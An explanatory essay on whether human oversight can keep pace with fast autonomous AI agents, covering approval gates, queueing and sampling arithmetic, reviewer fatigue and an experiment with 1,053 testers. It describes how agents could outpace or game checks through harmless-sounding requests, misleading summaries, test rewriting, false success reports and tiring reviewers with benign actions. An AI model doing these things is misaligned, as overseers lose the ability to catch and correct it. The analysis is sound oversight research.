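# Can human-speed oversight hold against fast autonomous AI agents?

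## How people oversee AI agents, and why speed matters

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent built on the same model can search a company's files, run code, send email or pay an invoice. It may finish dozens of steps while its user is still reading about the first. The user is often also the supervisor who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong.

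*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. These range from a permission button to a regulator's inquiry. Most of this is human-speed oversight, meaning that its pace depends on how fast people can read, judge and respond. The worry that this pace is too slow for machines is older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set it out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

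### The loop inside an agent

A typical agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model can't change anything outside the conversation, so developers add software that carries out the commands it writes, such as "open this file". The software adds each result to the text the model is working from, the model produces another command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. A person can review a workflow's steps before it runs, but not an agent's, because the model generates them during the run.

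Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If the user agrees, it adds the policy to its plan and carries on.

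Much of how such a run goes depends on things outside the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the "harness" (the surrounding software), the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness holds the memory, the permissions, the limits on rate and cost, and the points where the agent has to wait. People can therefore partly control an agent's speed without changing the model.

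### Where a person can step in

Suppose the expenses agent has misread a receipt and is about to claim 4,000 euros for a 40-euro dinner. The earliest chance to catch this is at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for permission before an action runs. Users of Anthropic's desktop product can set each kind of action to run freely, need approval or stay blocked. In its coding product, they can also approve a whole plan at the start. Gates slow the agent down, and people who face many of them begin to approve without looking (approval fatigue). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, proposes reducing the wait by holding only the actions that depend on the one under review and letting the rest proceed.

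Without a gate, the user can still watch the run and interrupt it, but the agent keeps working while the user reads, and a stop command prevents only what has not happened yet. The agent does some of the oversight by pausing to check in with the user. Anthropic reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. A supervisor who relies on those pauses needs the agent to recognise when it needs help.

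An accountant who reviews the month's expense claims is checking afterwards. This suits mistakes that someone can reverse, as a wrong claim usually is, but not the deletion of a database with no backup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, the standard tools for this stage, may not work on agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

The user may also give the result a bad rating, which the developer may later use in training. That won't correct this month's claim, but at best it will make the next version of the model less likely to repeat the error. Tax inspectors, courts, regulators, scientific referees and, ultimately, voters provide even slower checks from outside the company. They can change what whole industries do, but they normally act only after somebody has documented a pattern of cases.

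*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines several of these in its principle on human oversight, arguing that approving each action becomes impossible as chains of action grow longer. But having a person at one of these points does not guarantee effective oversight. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a reviewer needs good enough evidence to make a judgment, enough time to go through it, the right to intervene, and a practical way to change what happens next. If any of the four is missing, the approval is largely a formality. Speed directly reduces the time for review, and it often weakens the evidence too, because a log is of little use when it grows faster than anyone can read it.

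### Measures that stand in for what people want

Time is only half the difficulty. A reviewer with a free afternoon can still be looking at the wrong thing.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot measure directly. A programmer who wants working software, for example, checks whether it passes a set of tests. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are harmless as long as nobody tries to maximise them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once it becomes a target. Call-centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they close will close calls without solving the callers' problems.

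*Reward hacking* is the same problem in an AI system. The system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. For example, a coding agent scored on passing tests might rewrite the tests. This can happen without any ill will, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and editing a test can be easier than fixing the program.

Human judgement also becomes a proxy for quality when developers train on it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use it as a proxy for the human raters. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If raters tend to prefer the more confident answer, the model comes to sound confident whether or not it is right.

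An approval is also a proxy. It is supposed to mean that a person looked at the action and found it acceptable, but the software records only the click.

### Outpaced and gamed

Each of the five human checks on agents can therefore fail in two ways. A check is *outpaced* when it works too late or covers too little because the agent is faster than the reviewer. It is *gamed* when the agent formally passes it while defeating its purpose. A rough test is whether more time would have helped. If the user could have stopped the 4,000-euro claim with another ten seconds, the agent outpaced the check. If the user was relying on a summary that gave the amount as 40 euros, the agent gamed the check, and even ten more minutes with that summary would not have helped much.

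| Check | Outpaced when | Gamed when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | requests arrive faster than the user can read them | the request describes a risky action in harmless terms |
| Watching a run | the harm is complete before the user can stop it | the visible log omits the step that matters |
| Review afterwards | nobody can reverse the action any more | the finished work looks right and is wrong |
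| Ratings for training | the faulty model does its damage before retraining | answers please the raters without being correct |
| Outside institutions | practice changes faster than rules and inquiries | a system passes the audit and stays unsafe |

In practice the two overlap. A reviewer with too little time to examine an action checks something quicker instead, such as whether the explanation reads well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of a program). These shortcuts are sensible for a busy person, but nobody decided that they should stand in for examining the action, and they are likely to get cruder as reviewers have less time.

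Training can then make matters worse. A tired supervisor approves weak plans that an alert one would question, if the rationale is fluent. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, the model will drift towards whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In the paper's words, "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". This part of the position paper is an argument. The paper has evidence for some of the links, including people's preference for agreeable answers, but it does not measure the whole cycle in a deployed agent. Still, the mechanism requires only that approvals feed back into training and that reviewers get tired.

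An agent's honesty also affects whether people can intervene in time. If an agent reports success after a failure, people start investigating later, and a supervisor who could have stopped an honest agent in time may be too late.

### Wiener's argument

In a Chicago lecture in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May, Wiener argued that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He was disputing the view that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But he said it did not follow that they can do so in less time than the machine needs to act, or even within any given number of years. Over a limited range of tasks, the machines of his day were already faster and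 more precise than people, and could outdo them without being cleverer.

That conclusion holds even if the machine is neither smarter than people nor hostile to them. Wiener gives the example of a car that may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, an unfinished wiki page, explains that a car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. Better brakes shorten only the braking distance. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 28 metres before the car starts to brake.

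In Wiener's other main example, the owner of a bottle factory has programmed it for maximum productivity, and it goes on making bottles that nobody will buy. The unsold stock may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could presumably have shut the factory at any time in those six months, so his problem was a lack of information rather than slow reflexes. For Wiener, control depends on feedback. A person acts, learns the result and corrects the next action, so the power to stop a machine is of little use without timely information about when to use it. He compares the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because no signals arrive about the body's position.

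*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) builds on the same tradition, dividing control into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Its example is a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which will not keep a room comfortable however powerful the heater. A controller too slow to react could instead try to predict what the system will do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, considers this option but cautions that people may predict a complex, fast AI system poorly. Wiener gave an example of this difficulty: programs that learned checkers could clearly beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, although the programmers knew every rule.

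The bottle factory also used a bad proxy, productivity in place of profit. Wiener connected this problem to oversight, writing that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learned strategy from war games and won on points while sacrificing national survival. He feared the combination of a flawed measure and late intervention, since either is tolerable without the other.

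Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist behind IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* page quotes him as saying that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show come from its programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. This counts against Wiener's more dramatic passages, where he likens machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. It doesn't weaken Wiener's argument about timing, because the bottle factory followed its instructions exactly.

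### Must people react to every step?

The car example has a weakness. An engine fires thousands of times a minute, and most drivers avoid hitting walls without responding to any single firing. They look well ahead and slow down where they cannot see far. Speed limits and crash barriers also reduce the danger without requiring the driver to react. Wiener showed that control *may* fail when a machine takes in data faster than people can. The claim that it *must* fail also assumes that people need to react to every step, or at least to every step that could do serious harm. The 1960 article does not settle whether they do.

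Wiener seems not to have held this view himself. In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that people usually get what they want by checking their progress against their expectations at intermediate goals, so that they can turn back in time. He said he would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. For machine translation, he recommended that a human expert act as critic, choosing among alternatives sentence by sentence instead of judging only the finished text. He thought devices that fail harmlessly were useful against a danger somebody has already understood, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

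*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that people need not review every action of present-day agents by hand, provided that automated checks and narrow permissions keep the consequential actions within limits people can assess. This would let human-speed oversight avoid the problem in Wiener's car example, but only if there are few enough consequential actions for people to judge properly, and if someone can identify them before the agent takes them.

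## The arithmetic of review: delay, workload and sampling

Arithmetic partly limits how many consequential actions a person can judge properly. Suppose a company runs ten agents on its customer accounts, and each agent takes an action every five seconds. Together they take 7,200 actions an hour. A single employee who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action can review 120 an hour, or one in 60.

The numbers are invented, but real agents do write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At that rate, reading everything a single agent wrote would take a person six to nine times as long as the agent took to write it.

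### Exposure

The stopping distance of a car has a counterpart here. *Exposure* is the harm an agent can do between the start of a fault and the moment somebody stops it:

exposure = harmful actions per hour × harm per action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose one of the ten agents starts paying 20-euro refunds to customers who aren't owed them, one every five seconds. The reviewer notices after ten minutes, takes a minute to confirm the problem, and takes another minute to cut off the agent's access. At 240 euros a minute, the refunds cost 2,880 euros over those twelve minutes. Cutting off access instantly would save 240 euros, and noticing in half the time would save 1,200.

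Noticing problems was also the slowest part in an experiment with drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission. Aircraft spent an average of 264 seconds in trouble without the operator realising it. Working out and sending a solution took an average of 82 seconds, and waiting behind other aircraft took 35. The experiment counted unnoticed time only while the operator was doing nothing else, so operators were not simply too busy to respond. The group was small and the delays varied widely, but unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

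The formula doesn't help when the first harmful action does all the damage, as when an agent deletes a database that has no backup. When the damage comes from many small harms, a cap on actions per hour reduces the loss even if nobody reacts any faster.

### Queues

Suppose the company wants a person to review every action while the agents keep working. Actions arrive at a rate λ of 7,200 an hour, and one reviewer clears them at a rate μ of 120 an hour. The backlog grows by 7,080 actions an hour, so an action that joins the queue at the end of the first hour waits 59 hours. Keeping up with the ten agents would take more than 60 reviewers.

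The company could instead send the reviewer only the irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of actions by agents that use its models. At that rate, about 58 would arrive each hour, and the reviewer would be busy 48% of the time. This share, λ/μ, is the *utilisation*.

Requests still have to wait sometimes, because they arrive at irregular moments and some take longer to judge than others. Under the standard assumptions about this randomness, a new request has on average L others ahead of it. It is therefore decided after L + 1 reviews of average length 1/μ, so the average time from request to decision is W = (L + 1)/μ. L is also the arrival rate λ times the average time each request stays, or λW. Substituting this gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, and therefore W = 1/(μ − λ).

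| Agents | Irreversible actions per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 48% | about 1 minute |
| 15 | 86 | 72% | 1.8 minutes |
| 18 | 104 | 86% | 3.7 minutes |
| 20 | 115 | 96% | 12.5 minutes |
| 21 | 121 | 101% | grows without limit |

Doubling the number of agents from ten to twenty makes the delay about thirteen times as long. A reviewer can't store up idle minutes, and at 96% utilisation has few to spare for clearing a burst of requests. The same steep rise in delay makes the problem easy to fix if someone anticipates it. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average delay for twenty agents from 12.5 minutes to about 40 seconds.

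Whether 12.5 minutes is too long depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, compares the expected wait with how long someone has to undo the action before undoing it becomes harder or more expensive. If the wait is longer, the human check is too slow even though the queue is stable. In the paper's worked example, a purchase order of 50,000 euros or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software refuses it if no answer comes. With ten agents, the formula's assumptions imply that only about three requests in 100,000 would still be undecided after ten minutes. With twenty, about 45% would be, at least until refusals began to thin out the queue. Besanson refuses by default because a system that lets actions through when nobody is free has no human check exactly when it is busiest. However, this also stops a lot of legitimate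 work.

The averages in the table may also be too low, because real review times may vary more than the formula assumes. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose AI tools draft its work. Most drafts need only a short look, but a few contain errors that come back later as long repairs. As a result, the average human time per task falls while the average wait rises. Something similar could happen to the reviewer of the ten agents. Suppose 99 requests in 100 take 18 seconds to review and the hundredth takes 20 minutes. The average review time is still 30 seconds and utilisation is still 48%, but by the standard formula for such queues, the average wait before a review begins rises from 28 seconds to nearly four minutes. Bursts of requests also lengthen waits. If all ten agents finish a stage of work together and each asks for permission, the last one waits about five minutes for its answer.

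### Picking out the irreversible actions

The reviewer cannot pick out the 58 irreversible actions among the 7,200 each hour, because that would mean looking at all of them. Another person or system has to find them.

An automatic filter has to be very accurate to keep the queue manageable without missing irreversible actions. If it catches every irreversible action but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it adds 71 requests an hour to the 58, and the reviewer can't handle all 129. A filter that misses 5% of the irreversible actions lets about three an hour run without review. Making a filter less sensitive reduces false alarms but usually increases misses.

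For k reviewers who receive a share r of all cases, the queue stays stable only if λr/(kμ) is below 1. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives this condition for a system that decides the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to experts. When the experts run short of time, the system raises its permitted error rate so that fewer cases count as uncertain. This design is reasonable if someone has chosen the trade-off deliberately. But it means a company can always clear a backlog by sending people less to review, so a short queue is weak evidence that dangerous actions are reaching reviewers.

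### What sampling catches

The reviewer could also check a random sample of everything. This needs no filter, and it can find kinds of fault that nobody thought to filter for.

Let p be the share of actions the reviewer looks at and q the chance of recognising a bad one on sight. A given bad action then goes unnoticed with probability 1 − pq. If the n bad actions are independent of each other, the chance of catching at least one of them is

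1 − (1 − pq)^n

In the example, p is 1/60. If q is 0.5, each bad action has a 1 in 120 chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one in a hundred is about 57%. That chance reaches 95% after around 360 bad actions. The faulty refund agent makes one bad payment every five seconds, so on average the first catch comes after 120 payments, or ten minutes, which is the delay assumed in the exposure calculation.

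Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover that an agent has a persistent fault, but it is nearly useless for stopping a single disastrous command.

The result depends heavily on q, and 0.5 may be too high. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. The sabotage was disguised code, which is harder to spot than a wrong refund. But if q were 6%, the chance of noticing even one of the hundred bad actions would be under 10%.

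The assumption of independence can also fail. A reviewer might read one complete run in 60 instead of scattered single actions, because a run is easier to follow. If all hundred bad actions belong to the same run, the chance of catching at least one is then at most one in 60. The bad actions might also look so alike that a reviewer who is fooled by one is fooled by all of them. In that case, even with scattered sampling, the chance of catching at least one drops from 57% to about 41%.

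### How many agents can one person manage?

Two decades ago, robotics researchers asked how many robots one operator can manage and called the answer *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is the effort of dealing with the robot when it needs help, which they treat roughly as a time (here IT, for interaction time). Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write the same formula as NT/IT + 1. If a robot needs one minute of help and then runs for three, the operator can help three others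 in the meantime and manage four in all.

In the example, the formula gives very different results depending on which actions people must review. If an agent needs approval for every action, it works for five seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Fan-out is about 1.2, so the reviewer can manage one agent, which spends most of its time waiting. If only the irreversible 0.8% of actions need approval, an agent runs for about 625 seconds between requests and fan-out is nearly 22. This is slightly above the queue formula's limit of just under 21 because an agent makes no new requests while it waits for an answer.

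Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the effect of speed directly in *Fan-out*. They ran competitions in which people steered simulated robots through mazes, and measured fan-out, the average number of robots active at once. With a simple robot that stopped at every obstacle, tripling the speed cut fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles reached 5.1 in dense mazes and 9.1 in sparser ones. A faster machine reaches its next problem sooner, but the person still needs about as long to solve it. A more competent machine needs help less often, which raises fan-out. AI agents are becoming both faster and more competent, so fan-out could rise or fall.

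Crandall and colleagues present their formula as an upper bound for identical machines that don't affect one another. Agents editing the same code do, and a person who switches between them has to remember what each was doing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula, making it NT/(IT + WT) + 1. In their busier drone sessions, this lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop was in the most automated version, where the software armed and fired by itself and the operator had 30 seconds to veto. If similar losses applied to the ten-agent company, its limit of nearly 22 would fall to between 7 and 14. The comparison is loose because drones are not office software, but it suggests leaving a wide margin.

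The numbers are even lower in practice. Most of the 14 experienced developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 ran two to four coding agents at once, most commonly three. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it on 16 developers. Developers using it completed 63% more tasks per unit of time and could supervise about one more agent at peak. The dashboard did not significantly improve their sense of control or their perceived success in redirecting the agents. The test did not require systematic code review, so some of the extra output may not have been properly checked.

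### Oversight saturation

All these formulas assume that the reviewer has a fixed speed and accuracy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes what happens when people have more to review than they can handle, which it calls *oversight saturation*. The load grows with the number of agents. Reviewers start to trust the automated output and stop forming their own picture of the task, and approval fatigue sets in. Eventually they may disengage altogether and lose the skills the job requires. Reid and colleagues stress that this can develop unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

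The queue formula helps to explain why nobody sees it. Suppose the reviewer for twenty agents gets tired of the backlog and spends 10 seconds on each request instead of 30. The average time to a decision falls from 12.5 minutes to 15 seconds. A manager who tracks only the queue will conclude that the problem is solved, even though q may have fallen sharply.

For that reason the framework recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The framework also recommends tracking more than queue length, including how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The catch rate for planted errors is the most informative of these measurements because it estimates q directly. Reid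 and colleagues suggest comparing this rate under normal load with the rate when reviewers have ample time. They also advise having people make some decisions themselves to stay in practice.

The framework leaves each organisation to decide what load is sustainable. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the workload reaches 70% at about 14 agents, when the average time to a decision is still only a minute and a half and the queue looks manageable.

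### Can people keep up?

The case that human-speed oversight can't hold is strongest over the long run. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, includes a proof that if demand grows at a steady rate and review capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand admitted to review shrinks towards zero at the same rate. If the company went from ten agents to forty, its one reviewer could check no more than 0.42% of their actions, enough to cover about half of the irreversible ones. The company could hire more reviewers, but it would need to add them in proportion to the agents, which would remove much of the saving from using agents.

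However, each machine can need very little help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports on robots that learned handling tasks with occasional human rescue. One task required 21 seconds of help in about 41 minutes of running, and the most demanding required 42 seconds in about 23 minutes. Extrapolating from robots running one at a time, the paper estimates that ten would occupy a single operator between 8.5% and 31% of the time. It cautions that this average doesn't limit how many alarms can go off at once. Drone researchers still plan with this kind of calculation. *FleetScape* (2026), for example, used the fan-out equation to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for one pilot.

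People therefore cannot keep up if they have to review everything, but one person can properly review the irreversible actions of ten agents, with time to spare. That person depends on a filter that sorts 7,200 actions an hour, which is faster than any human reviewer can work. Problems were easier to spot in *Reverse to Advance*, because a robot that has dropped a test tube is visibly stuck, whereas an agent that pays the wrong refund keeps working with no visible sign of the error.

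## Approving actions before they run

Speed alone should be less of a problem for an approval gate than for other human checks, because the agent waits until somebody answers. If the answer is right, exposure is zero. But the person who reviews the ten agents can look at all 58 irreversible actions in an hour and still approve the dangerous ones, so the gate's effectiveness depends on how people use the pause.

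### What a gate assumes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the company's coding agent asked its user before running a command or changing a file. The software around the model checks each command against the user's permission rules before it can run, and runs it if a rule allows it. Otherwise, the software shows the command to the user, who can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the software not to ask again about similar commands. After a refusal, the model has to find another way or ask the user what to do.

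Asking users to approve an action before it runs protects them only if they read the request, can tell from the screen whether the action is safe, and agree with the company about what counts as safe.

The approval screen often shows reviewers too little to judge an action. A routine command that uploads code to a company's private repository can look like one that leaks it to a public repository. Harm can also build up over several steps. If an agent reads a password, writes it to a file and then publishes the file, a reviewer who sees one command at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

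People may also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the most cautious called only 45 safe. Real developers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. But if a company leaves the decision to whoever is at the keyboard, what gets approved will depend on that person's tolerance for risk.

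### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The best evidence on whether people read permission requests comes from a controlled experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement from August 2026. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

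The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, so we can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
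| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the software allowed would have raised the catch rate in this experiment from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, and a person who saw only a handful of requests might look harder at each. Still, these results don't support assuming that human reviewers would catch 13.6% of whatever the software misses, as they would if their errors were independent of the software's.

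Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. If each dangerous command is equally likely to be refused, a reviewer who refuses 17% of them approves about five on average before refusing one, and a reviewer who refuses 5% approves 19.

This decline is what people usually mean by approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than track anyone getting tired. The announcement does not report whether testers were randomly assigned to see the command early or late. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it is the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

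### What users do on their own projects

Records of real use are consistent with this, although they are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but careful reviewers would also approve almost everything if almost everything were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans and have opinions about them. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because many of them probably just wanted something else.

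Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. If prompts irritate people enough, they may end up reviewing very few actions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad in practice, such as allowing any Python program. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

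### How far the result carries

The testers worked on a machine set up for the study, so they had nothing to lose. Someone who approves a deletion there may be more careful with the only copy of their own work. The testers also didn't know the project, so they were less able to notice a command that didn't belong. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them should be more alert than usual.

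Anthropic sells auto mode, designed the comparison and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The result also measures only how often harmful commands were stopped, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The announcement does not report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the same experiment.

Anthropic offers a weaker comparison from real projects. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they gave the agent.

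For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate at any particular company. The conclusion that people miss most dangerous commands is more reliable, because even if the true catch rate on real projects were three times as high, reviewers would still approve about six in ten of those commands.

### Why people approve what they should refuse

The testers may have been able to recognise a dangerous command, since results from a browser game suggest that people often can when they expect one. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught two threats in three, and players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk. The players were volunteers and, unlike the testers, knew they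 were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. But looking for threats also led some players to block many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, and only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

In real work, threats are rare and people stop expecting them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and cockpits, where machines handled normal operation and people watched for faults. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plant managers sometimes tried to force attention by making operators write down the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" requires even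 less attention.

Bainbridge also pointed out how much a person needs to know before stepping in. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been answering email while an agent worked has a few seconds to do the same when a prompt appears. Operators are also asked to check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the work better than they do. Bainbridge called this task impossible because, if the computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

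Researchers later distinguished two habits people develop with machines that are usually right. *Complacency* is checking a machine too little. *Automation bias* is giving its output too much weight, so people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they normally do for a developer whose agent asks for permission in the middle of a project. Experts are prone to both. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second reviewer may help less than expected.

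An approval request encourages automation bias, because the agent has in effect recommended the action by proposing it. Adding an explanation could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues note that people seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor reviewers to a view before they have formed their own.

Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned about what happens over months. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. Bainbridge had made the same point about automated plants, which relied on monitors who had learned their skills as manual operators. The next generation would not have those skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of reduced critical thinking and vigilance among people who use AI for long periods, including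 early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this research concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, which differs from supervising an agent.

They also address the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action in a plan that is already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. It seems clear that loss of skill cannot explain the results of the 1,053-tester experiment, because the decline appeared within single sessions, and any loss of skill would add to that decline.

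### When asking more often makes things worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can let more danger through. Turan put this into a small model. An automated guard gives each of the 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a reviewer. If the reviewer has already handled ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

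Here C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request, to 60% after 45 requests and a floor of 20% after 65.

If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer spends about half the session at their lowest catch rate, and 57% of the dangerous actions get through. At the best threshold, the guard escalates 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. The guard lets some dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when reviewing the rest. The improvement depends on the guard's ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones. A guard that escalated actions at random would gain nothing by escalating fewer, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five.

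A developer who ignores reviewer fatigue could easily choose the worse policy, which is to escalate almost everything. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless question to the user and 50 to letting an action run that the guard should have blocked. With those values, that policy would have the lowest total penalty if the reviewer never tired.

An attacker can also exploit this policy by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones to tire the reviewer. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates 26%, the attack has no chance until there are about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the reviewer is as exhausted as under the stricter policy, so the better threshold only forces the attacker to use more harmless actions.

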